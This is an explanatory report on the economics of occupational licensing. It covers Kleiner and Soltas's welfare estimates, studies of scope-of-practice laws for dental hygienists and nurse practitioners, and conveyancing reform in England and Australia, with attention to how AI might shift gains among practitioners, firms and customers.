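Kleiner and Soltas conclude that licensing leaves workers worse off on average, despite a 15 percent raise, because the required training delays their careers by about 1.4 years. After allowing for people who later move or change jobs, this delay costs about 11 percent of lifetime income, and higher wages make up only about 60 percent of that loss.

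Some people still enter because they like the work enough to accept the loss, while those who like it less choose something else. If the higher wage fully made up for the training, as many people would choose the occupation as before. The fall in employment shows that it doesn't. Kleiner and Soltas estimate workers' loss by dividing this fall by three, a mid-range figure from earlier research on how readily people change occupations for better pay.

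Kleiner and Soltas estimate the loss to customers from the change in total spending on the occupation. They assume a demand elasticity of 3, so customers spend less on a service when its price rises more than its value to them does, and they multiply the change in spending by 0.6. They express the losses to workers and customers as a share of the occupation's *surplus*, which is what the two groups together would lose if the state banned the job. The total loss is about 12 percent of the surplus. Workers bear about 70 percent of that loss and customers 30 percent.

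In the table, the published results imply an employment fall of about 24 percent, not the headline 29 percent. The economists found a similar fall with an alternative statistical method. The right-hand column applies the same formula to one of their robustness checks, which compares licensed occupations only with similar occupations in the same state. They don't report the results of that check in this form.

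| Effect of licensing an occupation | Main estimate | Compared with similar occupations only |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly wage | +15% | +14% |
| Hours per worker | +3% | +3% |
| Number of workers | −24% | −8% |
| Total spending on the occupation | −6% | +8% |
| Workers' gain or loss (number of workers ÷ 3) | −8% | −3% |
| Customers' gain or loss (spending × 0.6) | −4% | +5% |
| Total, as a share of the occupation's surplus | −12% | +2% |

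*Rounded, so the rows may not add up exactly.*

The wage effect is almost the same in both columns, but the fall in employment shrinks by two thirds and is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Spillovers can't easily explain this. If people kept out of a licensed job moved into similar jobs, comparing the two would make the fall look larger. More likely, some states have fewer workers in a whole family of occupations for reasons unrelated to licensing. When Kleiner and Soltas compared neighbouring states instead, the fall was 19 percent. Workers were worse off in all their checks, while the effect on customers was usually small and could be positive or negative. The 15 percent wage premium is therefore much better supported than the 12 percent loss.

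Within that average, existing practitioners fare better than later entrants. When a state introduces a licence or tightens its requirements, it often lets existing practitioners carry on without the new training (known as grandfathering). They get the higher wage without the cost of the training, which everyone who enters later must bear. Kleiner and Soltas point out that this fits with incumbents often lobbying for licences that make the average worker worse off.

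### What customers get for the higher price

Kleiner and Soltas infer prices from wages. In their model, a service that costs $100 without licensing costs about $115 with it, and customers value the licensed version at about $112. Higher quality offsets 80 percent of the price increase, and the remaining loss is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

Data from online platforms suggest that customers value licences less than this. Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues (2024), in *Consumer Protection in an Online World*, studied people hiring tradespeople for home repairs and improvements. Customers responded to prices and reviews but hardly at all to whether the platform had verified a licence. Where state rules were stricter, fewer tradespeople competed for each job and prices were higher, but customers were no more satisfied. Blair and Fisher (2022), in *Does Occupational Licensing Reduce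 Value Creation on Digital Platforms?*, found that providers accepted fewer customer requests when the task required a licence.

These results don't flatly contradict Kleiner and Soltas. Licensing could raise what people pay for any electrician by keeping out the worst ones, even if nobody checks an individual electrician's licence. VoxEU's *Rethinking occupational entry regulations* notes that reviews give customers another way to judge a provider. A licence may therefore add less on a platform than it does for someone choosing from a phone book. Customers can also rate painting more easily than electrical wiring.

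There is little evidence on how licensing affects quality. The Institute for Justice, a law firm that campaigns against licensing, compiled earlier research in *Appendix C*. The table lists a negative effect on quality for mortgage brokers, measured by foreclosures, and mixed results for teachers.

The most recent test concerns cosmetologists. In *The trade-offs of changing occupational licensing requirements*, published by the Minneapolis Fed in December, Cramer and Narayan (2026) studied Wisconsin after it cut required training by 250 hours, about a sixth of the 1,500 hours most states required in 2017. The number of safety-related disciplinary actions appeared unchanged. Two multi-state studies by other researchers found that shorter requirements lowered the cost of schooling and increased the number of graduates. This agrees with Kleiner and Soltas, who identify training time as the main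 burden of a licence.

Every state has licensed cosmetologists since the 1960s, so this research measures the effect of a shorter course, not of removing the licence requirement. Disciplinary actions are also a poor measure of quality. Boards spend most of their time regulating entry, according to a book by Rebecca Allensworth that Marginal Revolution cites, and a customer with a bad haircut is more likely to change salons than to file a complaint.

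### Doctors and lawyers

Kleiner and Soltas left out doctors and lawyers, the professions at the centre of the debate about AI, because every state licenses them. They warn that their main findings provide no evidence about either profession.

They made a rough extrapolation from the occupations they could study, where customers valued licensing more when a larger share of workers nationally held a licence. The pattern implies that licensing would add almost nothing to what customers will pay in occupations that no state licenses, such as waiters. In occupations that every state licenses, it would add about 50 percent, enough for licensing to leave society better off.

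The direction is plausible, because a bad surgeon does more harm than a bad optician. But the figure for surgeons comes from extending a line fitted to occupations like opticians and electricians, and the values for the occupations in the data varied widely around that line. The figure also depends on customers judging the benefit of training correctly, and the usual argument for licensing doctors is that patients can't do this.

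Even if the 50 percent figure is right, it measures the value of requiring a medical licence at all, not the value of reserving each task for doctors. Patients might gain a great deal from a rule that only surgeons may operate and nothing from a rule that only doctors may renew a prescription.

### What the estimates imply for AI

Kleiner and Soltas's data end in 2018, before generative AI reached most workplaces, and none of these studies follows prices in a licensed occupation as a new technology cuts the time the work takes. They do measure the extra pay that licence holders have reason to defend. For example, an optician who earns $46,000 a year with a licence and would earn $40,000 without it could lose up to $6,000 a year if the state opened the job to anyone with good software, and could not get the training time back.

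Once the training is over, that $6,000 is economic rent, because the optician would stay in the job for less. Over a whole career, however, it may not repay the cost of the training. A recent graduate therefore has as much reason to resist the change as an older colleague whom the state excused from the training, though only the older one has clearly profited from the licence. The best-paid professions also have more to lose than they once did. Bae, Kleiner and colleagues (2025) found in *Analyzing the Effects of Occupational Licensing on Earnings Inequality* that the licence premium in those professions grew between 1983 and 2019.

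AI could also change what the training is worth to customers. In Kleiner and Soltas's model, a licence benefits society only if the training raises what customers will pay by enough to cover its cost. If software brings an untrained optician's work up to the standard of a trained one, the 1.4 years of training add cost but almost no value. But the training may become more valuable if the software makes mistakes that only a trained person notices.

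Comparing states could eventually show how licensing affects the share of productivity gains that reaches consumers as lower prices. Kleiner and Soltas count 21 states that license opticians and 29 that don't. If software halved the time needed to fit a pair of glasses, researchers could check whether prices fell faster in the 29 states without licensing. They can't make the same comparison for doctors, because every state licenses them, but states differ in which medical tasks they let nurses and other practitioners perform without a doctor.

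## Changes in scope-of-practice law: dental hygienists and nurse practitioners

States have often changed which tasks nurses and dental hygienists may do without a doctor or dentist, and economists have tracked what happened to pay, fees and patients afterward. These changes let less expensive workers do tasks that the law had reserved for more expensive ones, which resembles one effect AI may have.

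The clinic from the first section pays its doctor $200 for the two hours an assessment takes. In the US veterans' health service, nurse practitioners earn about half as much as physicians, according to Chan and Chen's *The Productivity of Professions* (2022). If the clinic's state lets a nurse practitioner on half the doctor's pay do the assessment alone, and it still takes two hours, the clinic saves $100, the same as when software halved the doctor's time. Part of that could go to the nurse as higher pay and the rest to the clinic's owner, the insurer or the patient, while the doctor gets none of it and has a new competitor.

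### How a difference-in-differences comparison works

Suppose some states start letting hygienists apply sealants, coatings that protect teeth from decay, without a dentist in the building. The table gives invented average fees before and after the change.

| | Fee before | Fee after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that changed the law | $50 | $53 | +$3 |
| States that kept the old law | $48 | $57 | +$9 |
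| Difference between the changes | | | −$6 |

A *difference-in-differences* comparison subtracts the change in fees in states without the new law from the change in states with it. Fees rose by $3 where the law changed and by $9 elsewhere. Without the new law, fees in the first group would probably have reached $59 instead of $53, so the law lowered them by about 10 percent. Looking only at the states with the new law would suggest that it raised fees by $3. Comparing the two groups only afterwards would show a gap of $4, which understates the effect because the first group used to be $2 more expensive.

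The main assumption in comparing states that changed their laws with states that did not is that fees in both groups would have risen equally without the changes. Nobody can observe that, but researchers can check whether fees in the two groups moved together in earlier years. Other events can also distort the comparison. Many states expanded Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, in the same years that some freed nurse practitioners from supervision. Dillender, Lo Sasso and colleagues (2022), in *Occupational Licensing and the Healthcare Labor Market*, therefore repeated their analysis without the states that had not expanded Medicaid and got much the same results. They also left out states that had freed nurse practitioners before the study began, because a state still adjusting to an earlier reform is a poor benchmark.

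### Dental hygienists

Dental hygienists clean teeth, apply sealants and fluoride, and take X-rays. Only a dentist may do most other procedures. When Morris Kleiner and Kyoung Won Park studied the rules in 2010, most states required hygienists to work under a dentist's direct supervision, which generally means the dentist must be on the premises. Some states at the time let hygienists own a practice. In Oregon, hygienists with a special permit may treat people with limited access to care without a dentist's supervision, according to *Evaluating the Impact of Expanded Practice Dental Hygienists in Oregon* (2016). A hygienist who may work alone but can't collect from insurers still needs a dentist to send the bill.

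Dentists influence these rules because, in most states, they hold most of the seats on the boards that license hygienists. North Carolina's dental board also tried to stop non-dentists from whitening teeth, and lost in the Supreme Court. Kleiner and Park used Census Bureau survey data from 2001 to 2007 to estimate what the hygienist rules were worth to dentists. According to Gorman's *The Effect of Licensing on Dentists and Hygienists* (2011), which summarises their paper, hygienists earned about 10 percent more in states that let them own practices, and about 6 percent more of them had jobs. The number of dentists grew by 1.5 percent a year in those states and by 2 percent elsewhere.

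Kleiner and Park calculated that loosening the rules would move about $1.34 billion from dentists to lower-paid hygienists and recover $80 million of lost output, assuming that the quality of care stayed the same. The transfer is about 17 times as large as the extra output, which suggests that the two professions were mostly fighting over who got paid for existing work. However, the study compares states with different rules, so other differences between those states could account for part of the 10 percent.

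Customers also appear to have gained. *Effects of occupational regulations on the cost of dental services* (Wing and Marier, 2014) used a large database of dental insurance claims to compare prices across states, and within states over time, as the list of basic procedures open to hygienists changed. Reserving a procedure for dentists raised its price by about 12 percent. Insurers and patients share that cost in proportions that depend on the insurance plan. The share of savings passed on to customers can't be calculated from the price difference alone, because it also depends on how much a practice saves by using a hygienist. If the practice's cost fell by the same amount as the price, customers got all of the saving, and if it fell by twice as much, they got half.

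Wing and Marier also found that allowing insurers to pay hygienists directly raised the share of people who used basic dental services within a year by 3 to 4 percentage points.

In many states the change was smaller. Hygienists kept working for dentists but gained permission to give local anaesthetic or nitrous oxide (laughing gas). The share of states allowing this grew from 14 percent in 1980 to 88 percent in 2018, according to Healthcare Economist's *How did scope of practice law changes impact use of dental hygienists?* (2024). One would expect the practice owner to get most of the benefit. When New York passed such a law, lawyers writing on JD Supra promoted it to dentists as a way to maximise their profits.

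In *How do dental practices respond to changes in scope of practice regulations?*, Nasseh, Bowblis and Wing (2024) studied how owners used the time freed by these changes, applying a difference-in-differences design to the American Dental Association's surveys of practices from 1989 to 2014. Practices hardly changed their staffing. In the first year, dentists handled about six fewer visits a week (9.9 percent), and patients waited one to two days less for an appointment. Practices also raised the share of their patients with public insurance by 14.8 percent. These patients bring in less money per visit, so an owner with spare hours has more reason to accept them.

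Some of the gain therefore reached low-income people as appointments they could not otherwise get. Dentists may have kept another part as shorter days or longer procedures, since their visits fell while their staff numbers stayed about the same. The results that Healthcare Economist reports don't include owners' profits, fees or hours of leisure, so they don't show how the gain was split between owners and patients.

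Wider scope is also associated with better oral health, although this evidence is weaker. In *Expanded Scopes of Practice for Dental Hygienists Associated With Improved Oral Health*, Langelier, Continelli and colleagues (2016) scored each state's rules for hygienists on a numerical index. Adults in states with wider scope were more likely to have lost no teeth to decay or disease. Georgia, Mississippi and North Carolina had restrictive rules each time the researchers scored them, according to slides from the Center for Health Workforce Studies (2017). The ADHA, the hygienists' trade association, compares Colorado, where hygienists have full autonomy and 10 percent of low-income adults describe their oral health as poor, with Mississippi, where 27 percent do. But the two states differ in many other ways that affect teeth, and neither the index study nor the ADHA comparison follows a state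 before and after it changed its law.

Minnesota went further and created a new occupation, the dental therapist. Dental therapists work under a dentist's indirect supervision, filling cavities and doing other routine repairs that hygienists may not. Minnesota requires them to treat people who lack access to care. Vermont later authorised them too. County Health Rankings' evidence review, *Allied dental professional scope of practice*, concludes that dental therapists increase access to care and reduce cavities, especially in programmes for children from low-income families. Minnesota's requirement directs the benefit to poorer patients, regardless of whether fees fall.

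### Nurse practitioners' pay

Nurse practitioners are registered nurses with further training, usually a master's degree, who diagnose illnesses and prescribe drugs. There are about a third as many nurse practitioners as physicians. Restrictive states require nurse practitioners to sign a collaborative agreement with a physician, who may have to consult with them and review patient records (Styrsky, Matias and Cavanaugh 2025, *Nurse Scope of Practice and Collaborative Agreements*). Some agreements cover all of a nurse practitioner's work, and others cover only prescribing. The agreements can be expensive, according to Shakya, so abolishing them takes income from the physicians who sign them.

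Nine states gave nurse practitioners full independence between 2013 and 2017, and nearly half of all states had done so by 2020. Wisconsin has since followed, and *Wisconsin’s nurses just got more freedom*, an opinion piece in the Milwaukee Journal Sentinel, welcomed the change. New laws take time to have an effect, though. Wisconsin's nursing board was still drafting its rules on advanced practice nurses ahead of its June 2026 meeting, according to an agenda from the Wisconsin Department of Safety and Professional Services (2026). Illinois took a year and a half to write its rules, and Connecticut requires nurse practitioners to work 2,000 hours under a physician's supervision before they can practice independently.

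Dillender and colleagues studied the effects of full independence for nurse practitioners using data from the 2010s. Online job adverts for nurse practitioners rose by about 30 percent, starting two years after the law changed. In a Census Bureau survey that included 12,182 full-time nurse practitioners, earnings rose by 5 to 6 percent, or about $5,000 a year on the average salary of $94,000. The number of nurse practitioners was growing quickly across the country, but in the first four years it grew no faster where the law had changed, probably because training takes so long. Pay rose because the law increased demand for nurse practitioners without increasing their supply.

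Self-employment among nurses also rose by 1.8 percentage points, from a base of about 3 percent, and the newly self-employed could keep whatever share of the saving would otherwise have gone to an employer. The supply of nurse practitioners may catch up later, since more registered nurses pursue advanced degrees in states with wider scope, according to the Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Improving Health Care Service Delivery*. A larger supply would push their pay back down and leave more of the saving for others.

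The effect on physicians' earnings is less clear. In *Relaxing Occupational Licensing Requirements*, Kleiner, Marier and colleagues (2016) used survey data from 2001 to 2013 and found that physicians earned less where nurse practitioners had more independence. For 2010 to 2019, Bhai and Mitchell (2025) found higher pay for nurse practitioners and no effect on physicians in *New evidence on the labor market effects of scope of practice laws*. Dillender and colleagues found a possible dip in physicians' earnings just after the change, but it didn't appear in their year-by-year estimates. Survey data also measure the best-paid doctors poorly because the Census Bureau hides the highest incomes, which affected 29 percent of the physicians in that study.

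Smaller reforms have had little effect. Some states limit how many nurse practitioners one physician may supervise. Smith and Markowitz (2025), in *Nurse practitioner oversight ratios and labor market outcomes*, studied the end of these limits in New York, Nevada and Pennsylvania. The supply of nurse practitioners hardly changed in any of the three states, and neither wages nor hours changed in New York, probably because most physicians were already supervising fewer nurse practitioners than the limit allowed.

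### Why fees respond less than pay

The best evidence that looser scope-of-practice rules lower prices comes from well-child visits, which are routine check-ups for healthy children. Kleiner and colleagues found in insurance claims that stricter rules for nurse practitioners raised the price of a visit by 3 to 16 percent, with no sign of better quality or safety. Most American insurance plans now cover these visits at no charge, so families would benefit from a price cut only through lower premiums.

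However, a 2014 study by the economist Kevin Stange, cited by Chan and Chen, found that a larger supply of nurse practitioners had minimal impact on the use of care, access to it or its price. One reason, given by Currie, Li and Schnell (2023) in *The Effects of Competition on Physician Prescribing*, is that new competitors can't change prices much in the short run, because insurers and practices negotiate them in advance and Medicare sets its own. Until the next negotiation, a practice that replaces a doctor's hour with a nurse's hour keeps what it saves on the doctor's pay, minus what it pays the nurse.

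Insurers can also save money if patients need less care. Wallace, Bhai and Hughes (2025), in *The effects of nurse practitioner scope of practice laws*, found that giving nurse practitioners full independence reduced total health care costs for people with type 2 diabetes by about 20 percent in urban areas. That is a very large effect for a law that changes only who oversees some of their care, so it needs confirmation. In rural areas, people with diabetes used fewer advanced medical services, which could mean that better routine care kept them healthier or that they had trouble getting specialist treatment.

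### Competing for patients without cutting the fee

Even if fees don't fall, patients may benefit from shorter trips, earlier appointments or more attention, because practices that can't compete on price compete in other ways. *Variations in Nurse Practitioner full practice authority in the United States*, a national difference-in-differences study, found that letting nurse practitioners work independently increased visits to them and reduced non-urgent use of emergency departments. Earlier work by Traczynski and Udalova, described by Dillender and colleagues, also found more frequent check-ups and less use of emergency rooms.

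The improvements seem to be largest for people whom doctors serve least. In a talk at a symposium for nursing regulators, McMichael (2026) reported fewer hospital admissions for conditions that good routine care can usually control, such as diabetes and high blood pressure. The data covered hospital discharges in several states from 2010 to 2019, and admissions fell most among Medicaid patients. Parents also rated their children's health higher after states loosened restrictions on nurse practitioners, according to *The effects of occupational licensing reform for nurse practitioners on children's health*, though parents' ratings are less objective than hospital records.

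Competition for patients can also do harm. Between 2006 and 2018, nearly a third of states began letting nurse practitioners prescribe controlled drugs, such as opioids, without a physician. Using comprehensive prescription data, Currie and colleagues found that general practitioners responded by writing more prescriptions for opioids and controlled anti-anxiety drugs. These doctors also more often prescribed opioids with benzodiazepines, a common type of sedative, a combination that guidelines advise against, and fatal overdoses rose.

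Currie and colleagues attribute the rise in prescribing to doctors trying to keep patients who might leave. Prescribing rose more in places that already had more nurse practitioners per general practitioner, and it didn't rise among specialists who don't compete with nurse practitioners. General practitioners also lost business, seeing fewer Medicare patients after the change. Some patients were worse off because they received the prescriptions they asked for.

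Two other studies partly disagree with Currie and colleagues. Cusimano and Maestas (2024), in *High-Risk Opioid Prescribing and Nurse Practitioner Independence*, compared six states that adopted independence with ten neighbours that didn't, and found no change in high-risk opioid prescribing over the next 24 months. Their study covered different laws and a different outcome, so both results could be right. McMichael (2020) reported that independence reduced opioid prescribing by physicians. Currie and colleagues attribute their disagreement with McMichael to differences between the two analyses.

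### Is the cheaper worker's care worse?

The American Medical Association, which represents doctors, says independent nurse practitioners endanger patients. Its article *Nurse practitioners’ care linked to 11% longer stays in the ED* relies on Chan and Chen's study, the strongest evidence for that view.

In December 2016 the US Veterans Health Administration allowed nurse practitioners to work without physician supervision. Chan and Chen examined 1.1 million visits to its emergency departments, comparing patients who came to the same department at similar times but with different numbers of nurse practitioners on duty. Patients don't know who is on duty when they fall ill, so chance largely decided who treated them. This matters because departments usually give nurse practitioners the healthier patients, which makes them look better than physicians in a simple comparison.

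After that correction, nurse practitioners did worse on average. Their patients stayed 11 percent longer, cost 7 percent more to treat (about $66 each, according to the AMA), and were 20 percent more likely to be hospitalized within 30 days for something that better care could have prevented. Chan and Chen found no statistically significant difference in deaths.

If the veterans' service gave nurse practitioners a quarter of its emergency patients, it would save about $68 million a year in wages but spend an extra $197 million on other things, for a net cost of $129 million. The service bears the whole loss because it both employs the staff and pays for the care. A private practice that bills for extra tests might not bear that loss, because the insurer would pay for them.

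But the gap depends heavily on the patient. If nurse practitioners treated only the least complex quarter of cases, the net cost would be about a fifth as large. The gap between the professions is also smaller than the gaps within them. A randomly chosen nurse practitioner was more productive than a randomly chosen physician 38 percent of the time. Yet departments set pay and assigned cases mostly by profession, and hardly paid better practitioners more or gave them harder cases.

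Only about 4 percent of nurse practitioners work in emergency care, compared with about a third in primary care, where the evidence is more favourable. Kleiner and colleagues found no change in the quality of primary care, and Alexander and Schnell, cited by Dillender and colleagues, found fewer deaths related to mental illness after nurse practitioners gained independent prescribing. Older randomised trials mostly found no difference between nurse practitioners and physicians, but Chan and Chen point out that some compared fewer than ten of each, too few to detect a moderate difference. A larger 2025 study of veterans' primary care by Currie and Zhang found that nurse practitioners and physician assistants may do no worse than physicians, although most of them still had a physician overseeing them at the time.

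The safety objection is reasonable for complicated emergencies but weak for routine care. Independence may make the two harder to keep separate, because patients choose their own provider. Ahn (2025), in *The Impact of Nurse Practitioner Autonomy on Patient Sorting and Health Outcomes*, found that people with several chronic conditions visited nurse practitioners more than physicians after states granted full independence. These patients' cases are closer to the complex ones in which Chan and Chen found the largest gap.

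### The limit of the comparison with AI

All these laws changed who could do the work, but an hour of a nurse practitioner's time produced about as much care as before. The laws also did not speed up growth in the number of nurse practitioners in the first four years. That is one reason so much of the gain went into their pay. Software that let each nurse practitioner see twice as many patients would act like an increase in supply as soon as clinics installed it. Fees could then fall by more than the 3 to 16 percent seen for well-child visits, provided that insurers pushed for it.

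AI also affects incumbents differently from changes in scope-of-practice law. Dentists and doctors could gain from a wider scope for hygienists and nurse practitioners only by employing them, and could lose patients to those who left to set up their own practices. AI makes doctors faster too, so if it arrives while the scope rules stay the same, doctors may keep a gain that a change in the law would have given to nurses. The software's seller can also take part of the saving, whereas nobody owned the change in the law.

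AI and a wider scope of practice could also arrive together, as machines and new duties for technicians did in pharmacy. Chan and Chen found that nurse practitioners ordered more scans and formal consultations than physicians did, perhaps to make up for having less training. Software that supplied some of the missing knowledge might narrow that gap and make nurse practitioners, who earn less, cheaper overall, including in cases where the Veterans Health Administration now loses money by using them. But where the law still requires an agreement with a physician, nurse practitioners would have to keep paying for it no matter how good the software became.

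## Conveyancing: the end of the solicitors' monopoly and the move online

Conveyancing is the legal transfer of a property. The buyer's side checks that the seller owns the property and that nobody else has a claim on it, such as a lease or a right of way. Both sides agree a contract, and on settlement day the buyer pays and receives the legal title. Usually the buyer also takes out a new mortgage and the seller repays an old one.

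Conveyancing has been through both of the changes that AI could bring to a licensed profession, new competitors and less time spent on each job. In the 1980s England let a new occupation compete with solicitors, much as American states later let nurse practitioners compete with doctors. In the 2010s Australia moved settlement online, which reduced the time that conveyancers and banks spend on each sale. Clients usually pay for conveyancing themselves rather than through an insurer, so cost savings can reach them faster than in medicine.

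### England: fees changed before the competitors arrived

Until 1973 English solicitors charged for conveyancing on fixed scales. After that they could set their own fees, but the law still reserved the paid work for them. A royal commission that studied conveyancing across the country six years after the change reported no price war, careless work or bankruptcies, though opponents of similar reforms elsewhere later blamed the end of the scales for all three.

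In 1983 Austin Mitchell, a Labour member of parliament, introduced a bill to end the solicitors' monopoly. The government promised its own law, which Parliament passed in 1985. The first licensed conveyancers, who qualify only in property work, began practising in 1987, according to Indecon's *Research Study on the Creation of a new Profession of Conveyancer* (2023), a comparison of several countries for Ireland's legal services regulator.

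Domberger and Sherr (1987), in *Competition in Conveyancing*, studied what solicitors charged between 1983 and 1985, when competitors might enter the market but none had started work. Unlike earlier researchers, they collected fee data from clients rather than solicitors, who had a reason to make their charges look modest. They found that the threat of entry had significantly changed how solicitors priced the work.

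Solicitors had been charging much more to transfer an expensive house than a cheap one, although the work is similar. This price discrimination declined as solicitors competed harder with one another, but a considerable amount remained. The owners of expensive houses presumably gained most, because they had been paying the most above cost.

Clients saved less money than this suggests, because house prices rose steeply in the same two years. In an invented example, competition cuts a solicitor's fee from 1 percent of the price to 0.8 percent, but the house goes from £30,000 to £37,500, so the fee is £300 both times. Similarly, American estate agents' percentage later fell while their fee on a typical house rose.

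Solicitors had several reasons to lower their fees before competitors could undercut them. Much of their work comes through recommendation, so firms known for high fees would have been the first to lose clients in 1987. Low fees also discourage people from training as conveyancers. And clients learned from the political argument about the monopoly, perhaps for the first time, that they could question fees.

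The Law Society, the solicitors' professional body, also began to let its members advertise in 1984. Some of the change in fees may come from advertising rather than the prospect of new competitors. The two effects are hard to separate because solicitors had more reason to advertise once they expected rivals. All English solicitors faced the threat of competition at the same time, so there was no unaffected group to compare them with, unlike in the American studies of nurses and hygienists.

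Lower fees could also have meant hastier work. Domberger and Sherr (1989) studied both price and quality in *The impact of competition on pricing and quality of legal services*. Economists usually cite the article as evidence that clients did not become less satisfied as competition increased.

### Competition or the housing slump?

Fees fell much further in the years after licensed conveyancers started work. By one estimate, they dropped by 45 percent in real terms between 1986 and 1993. Open entry may not explain the whole drop, because England also had a severe recession, and the volume of residential conveyancing halved between 1988 and 1992.

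The earlier model of a fixed number of competing practitioners gives a rough idea of how far the slump alone could have cut fees. If demand halves at every price, the fee falls by half when the demand elasticity is 1 and by three quarters when it is 0.5. The elasticity for conveyancing is probably well below 1, so on these assumptions the slump would more than account for the 45 percent fall.

The model overstates the effect, because solicitors can do more divorces and wills when the housing market is quiet. But this evidence doesn't show that the new conveyancers caused the fall in fees. If they did, fees should have stayed low after home sales recovered, and checking that requires a consistent series of fees covering both the slump and the recovery.

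Domberger and Sherr's evidence doesn't have this problem because their data come from a rising market, when solicitors had plenty of work and little other reason to charge less. The smaller change in the mid-1980s is therefore better evidence that entry affects fees than the much larger fall that followed.

Solicitors still do most conveyancing. Indecon put the licensed conveyancers' share at around 9 percent of consumers and the typical fee in England and Wales at around €900. Price competition is also weaker than one might expect after more than 35 years of open entry. The Legal Services Board's *Prices of Individual Consumer Legal Services 2024*, a survey with 1,534 responses covering conveyancing, divorce, and wills and probate, found that prices for the same service varied significantly and that the spread had widened since 2020. The Board, which oversees legal regulators in England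 and Wales, attributes the widening partly to inflation and partly to a different regional mix of firms in the sample.

There is some evidence that conveyancing firms with better service charge more, so some of the price variation reflects quality. But firms that quote a fixed price are often cheaper than those that give estimates, which suggests that many clients don't compare quotes. A firm with such clients could keep most of its savings from AI, even with thousands of competitors.

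### Why Scotland's new profession attracted 11 people

Scotland created a similar profession in 1997. Only 11 people joined, and in 2003 it closed to newcomers. Candidates needed a degree-level education and a year of training with a solicitor or an independent conveyancer, which is a lot to require for a licence that covers one kind of work.

The newcomers also had trouble reaching clients. Many Scottish solicitors are estate agents too, and charge a combined fee for selling the house and transferring the title, so someone who offered only the transfer was competing for part of a package. Prices were hard to compare as well. As late as 2020, the UK's competition regulator found that 20 percent of Scottish conveyancing solicitors had no website and only 6 percent published price information. Indecon suggests these explanations but doesn't claim to know which mattered most.

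New South Wales and Victoria, by contrast, have about 2,000 conveyancers' practices and some 11,500 solicitors' practices. Conveyancers make up around 15 percent of the firms in the market, enough to give clients a real alternative. The threat of entry changed English fees in the 1980s because solicitors expected many people to take up the new licence, whereas Scotland's eleven conveyancers were too few to have the same effect.

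Indecon's figures allow only a rough comparison of how common separate conveyancers are, because some are shares of consumers, some of firms and some of practitioners.

| Place | Separate conveyancers | Typical fee |
|---|---|---|
| Ireland | None | €1,800 |
| Scotland | 11 people in total | €1,000 |
| England and Wales | 9% of UK consumers | €900 |
| New South Wales and Victoria | 15% of firms | €567 |
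| New Zealand | Under 2% of practitioners | €485–625 |

Conveyancing costs twice as much in Ireland, where solicitors don't compete with conveyancers, as it does in England. But Irish solicitors also check planning permission, search an old registry of deeds and deal with the tax authority, and Indecon warns that it can't always establish cause from these comparisons. Conveyancing is only about 10 percent cheaper in England than in Scotland, even though England has far more conveyancers.

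Residential conveyancing brings in 29 percent of the fee income of small solicitors' practices in Ireland. If conveyancing fees fell to the English level and the number of sales stayed the same, these practices would lose about a seventh of their income. Clients of Irish solicitors, who buy nearly 61,000 homes a year, would save around €55 million a year.

New Zealand fits the explanation that open entry lowers fees worst, because it has very few conveyancers but some of the lowest fees. It also has a well-developed online system for transferring property, as do New South Wales and Victoria, while Ireland has none. Online systems may therefore account for part of the apparent effect of open entry.

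### Australia puts settlement on one platform

When property settlements in Australia were done on paper, representatives of the buyer, the seller and their banks met to exchange documents and cheques, then took the papers to the land registry. Now they prepare the documents in a shared online workspace, and the platform moves the money and sends the transfer to the registry at the same time. Conveyancers and lawyers still do the work for their clients, so the software shortened part of the licensed job without opening it to anyone else.

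The platform is PEXA, short for Property Exchange Australia. State governments set it up in 2010, and large banks later bought shares. In January 2019 the governments sold their shares to a group that included Commonwealth Bank, and the company listed on the stock exchange in 2021.

PEXA handles around 99 percent of electronic transactions, according to IPART's *Electronic Lodgment Network Operator service fees* (2026). IPART, the New South Wales pricing tribunal, is reviewing the fees on behalf of all the states and territories. In 2024–25 PEXA processed 3.95 million transactions, counting each party's part in a sale separately. Its only competitor, Sympli, processed about 33,900.

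Everyone involved in a sale has to use the same platform, so a conveyancer who joins Sympli can use it only when the other side and both banks have joined. This requirement also slowed the adoption of online conveyancing at first. If 30 percent of practitioners use a system, the chance that both sides of a sale use it is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 percent. Most states eventually made online conveyancing compulsory for most transactions, which solved that problem and removed paper as a competitor. An AI drafting tool wouldn't be protected from rivals in this way, because the buyer's conveyancer can use one product and the seller's another.

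Governments planned to make the platforms connect to each other, so that each party could choose its own. The banks objected, and officials concluded that the change would be complex and costly, with uncertain benefits. In March 2026 the states and territories dropped the plan. The Australian stock exchange operator then sold its 49 percent of Sympli for a nominal sum. A digital conveyancing firm complained that the decision favoured one of the country's largest banks (Williams, 2026, *Lack of property settlement reform sets major bank up for monopoly*). Commonwealth Bank was one of PEXA's two largest shareholders in 2024–25.

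### What the platform saves conveyancers

The main estimate of conveyancers' savings comes from *Impacts of e-Conveyancing on the conveyancing industry* (2018), a report PEXA hired Deloitte Access Economics to write. Deloitte compared how long each task took on paper and online, using interviews, workshops and a survey of practitioners.

In 2016–17, when 2 percent of lodgements went through the platform, practitioners gained about A$3 million. Extra costs, such as doing the work twice when one party insisted on paper, used up all but A$0.2 million of that. The consultants expected a net gain of around A$89 million a year once every transaction was online, or about A$60 for each of the 1.5 million property transactions in 2016–17.

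The $89 million is a forecast, and the workshops involved only 12 practitioners. The consultants also treated PEXA's fee as a cost to the practitioner. A practitioner who adds the fee to the client's bill keeps more than $60, and the client pays the difference. Deloitte Access Economics says it did not examine whether practitioners would use the gain to raise their profit margins or cut their prices.

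### What the pricing tribunal found

PEXA's fees have risen with inflation since 2019, when the rules began to cap annual increases at that rate. The number of transactions it handled grew by 393 percent between 2017–18 and 2024–25. Most of a platform's costs are fixed, so each transaction became much cheaper to process, but the fee stayed the same in real terms. New South Wales's rules let an official require smaller increases by subtracting a "factor" from inflation each year, but the official has set it at zero every year since 2018–19.

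To decide what PEXA should earn, the tribunal used a method that regulators apply to water and electricity networks. The main parts are:

allowed revenue = operating costs + depreciation + (rate of return × asset base)

The tribunal put PEXA's asset base, the money invested in the business that customers have yet to pay back, at $367.6 million. This includes $136.3 million in running costs from the years before PEXA could cover them. A return of 6.5 percent a year after inflation would give investors about $24 million, compared with operating costs of about $164 million in 2027–28.

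In its draft report of July 2026, the tribunal concluded that PEXA earns more than it needs to cover its costs and a reasonable return, and that its regulated revenue should fall by around 20 percent. The tribunal would cut only transfer fees, by 14.6 to 36.6 percent in the first year depending on the type of transfer, and let all other fees keep rising with inflation. The new fees would last four years and could not start before 1 July 2027 (How, 2026).

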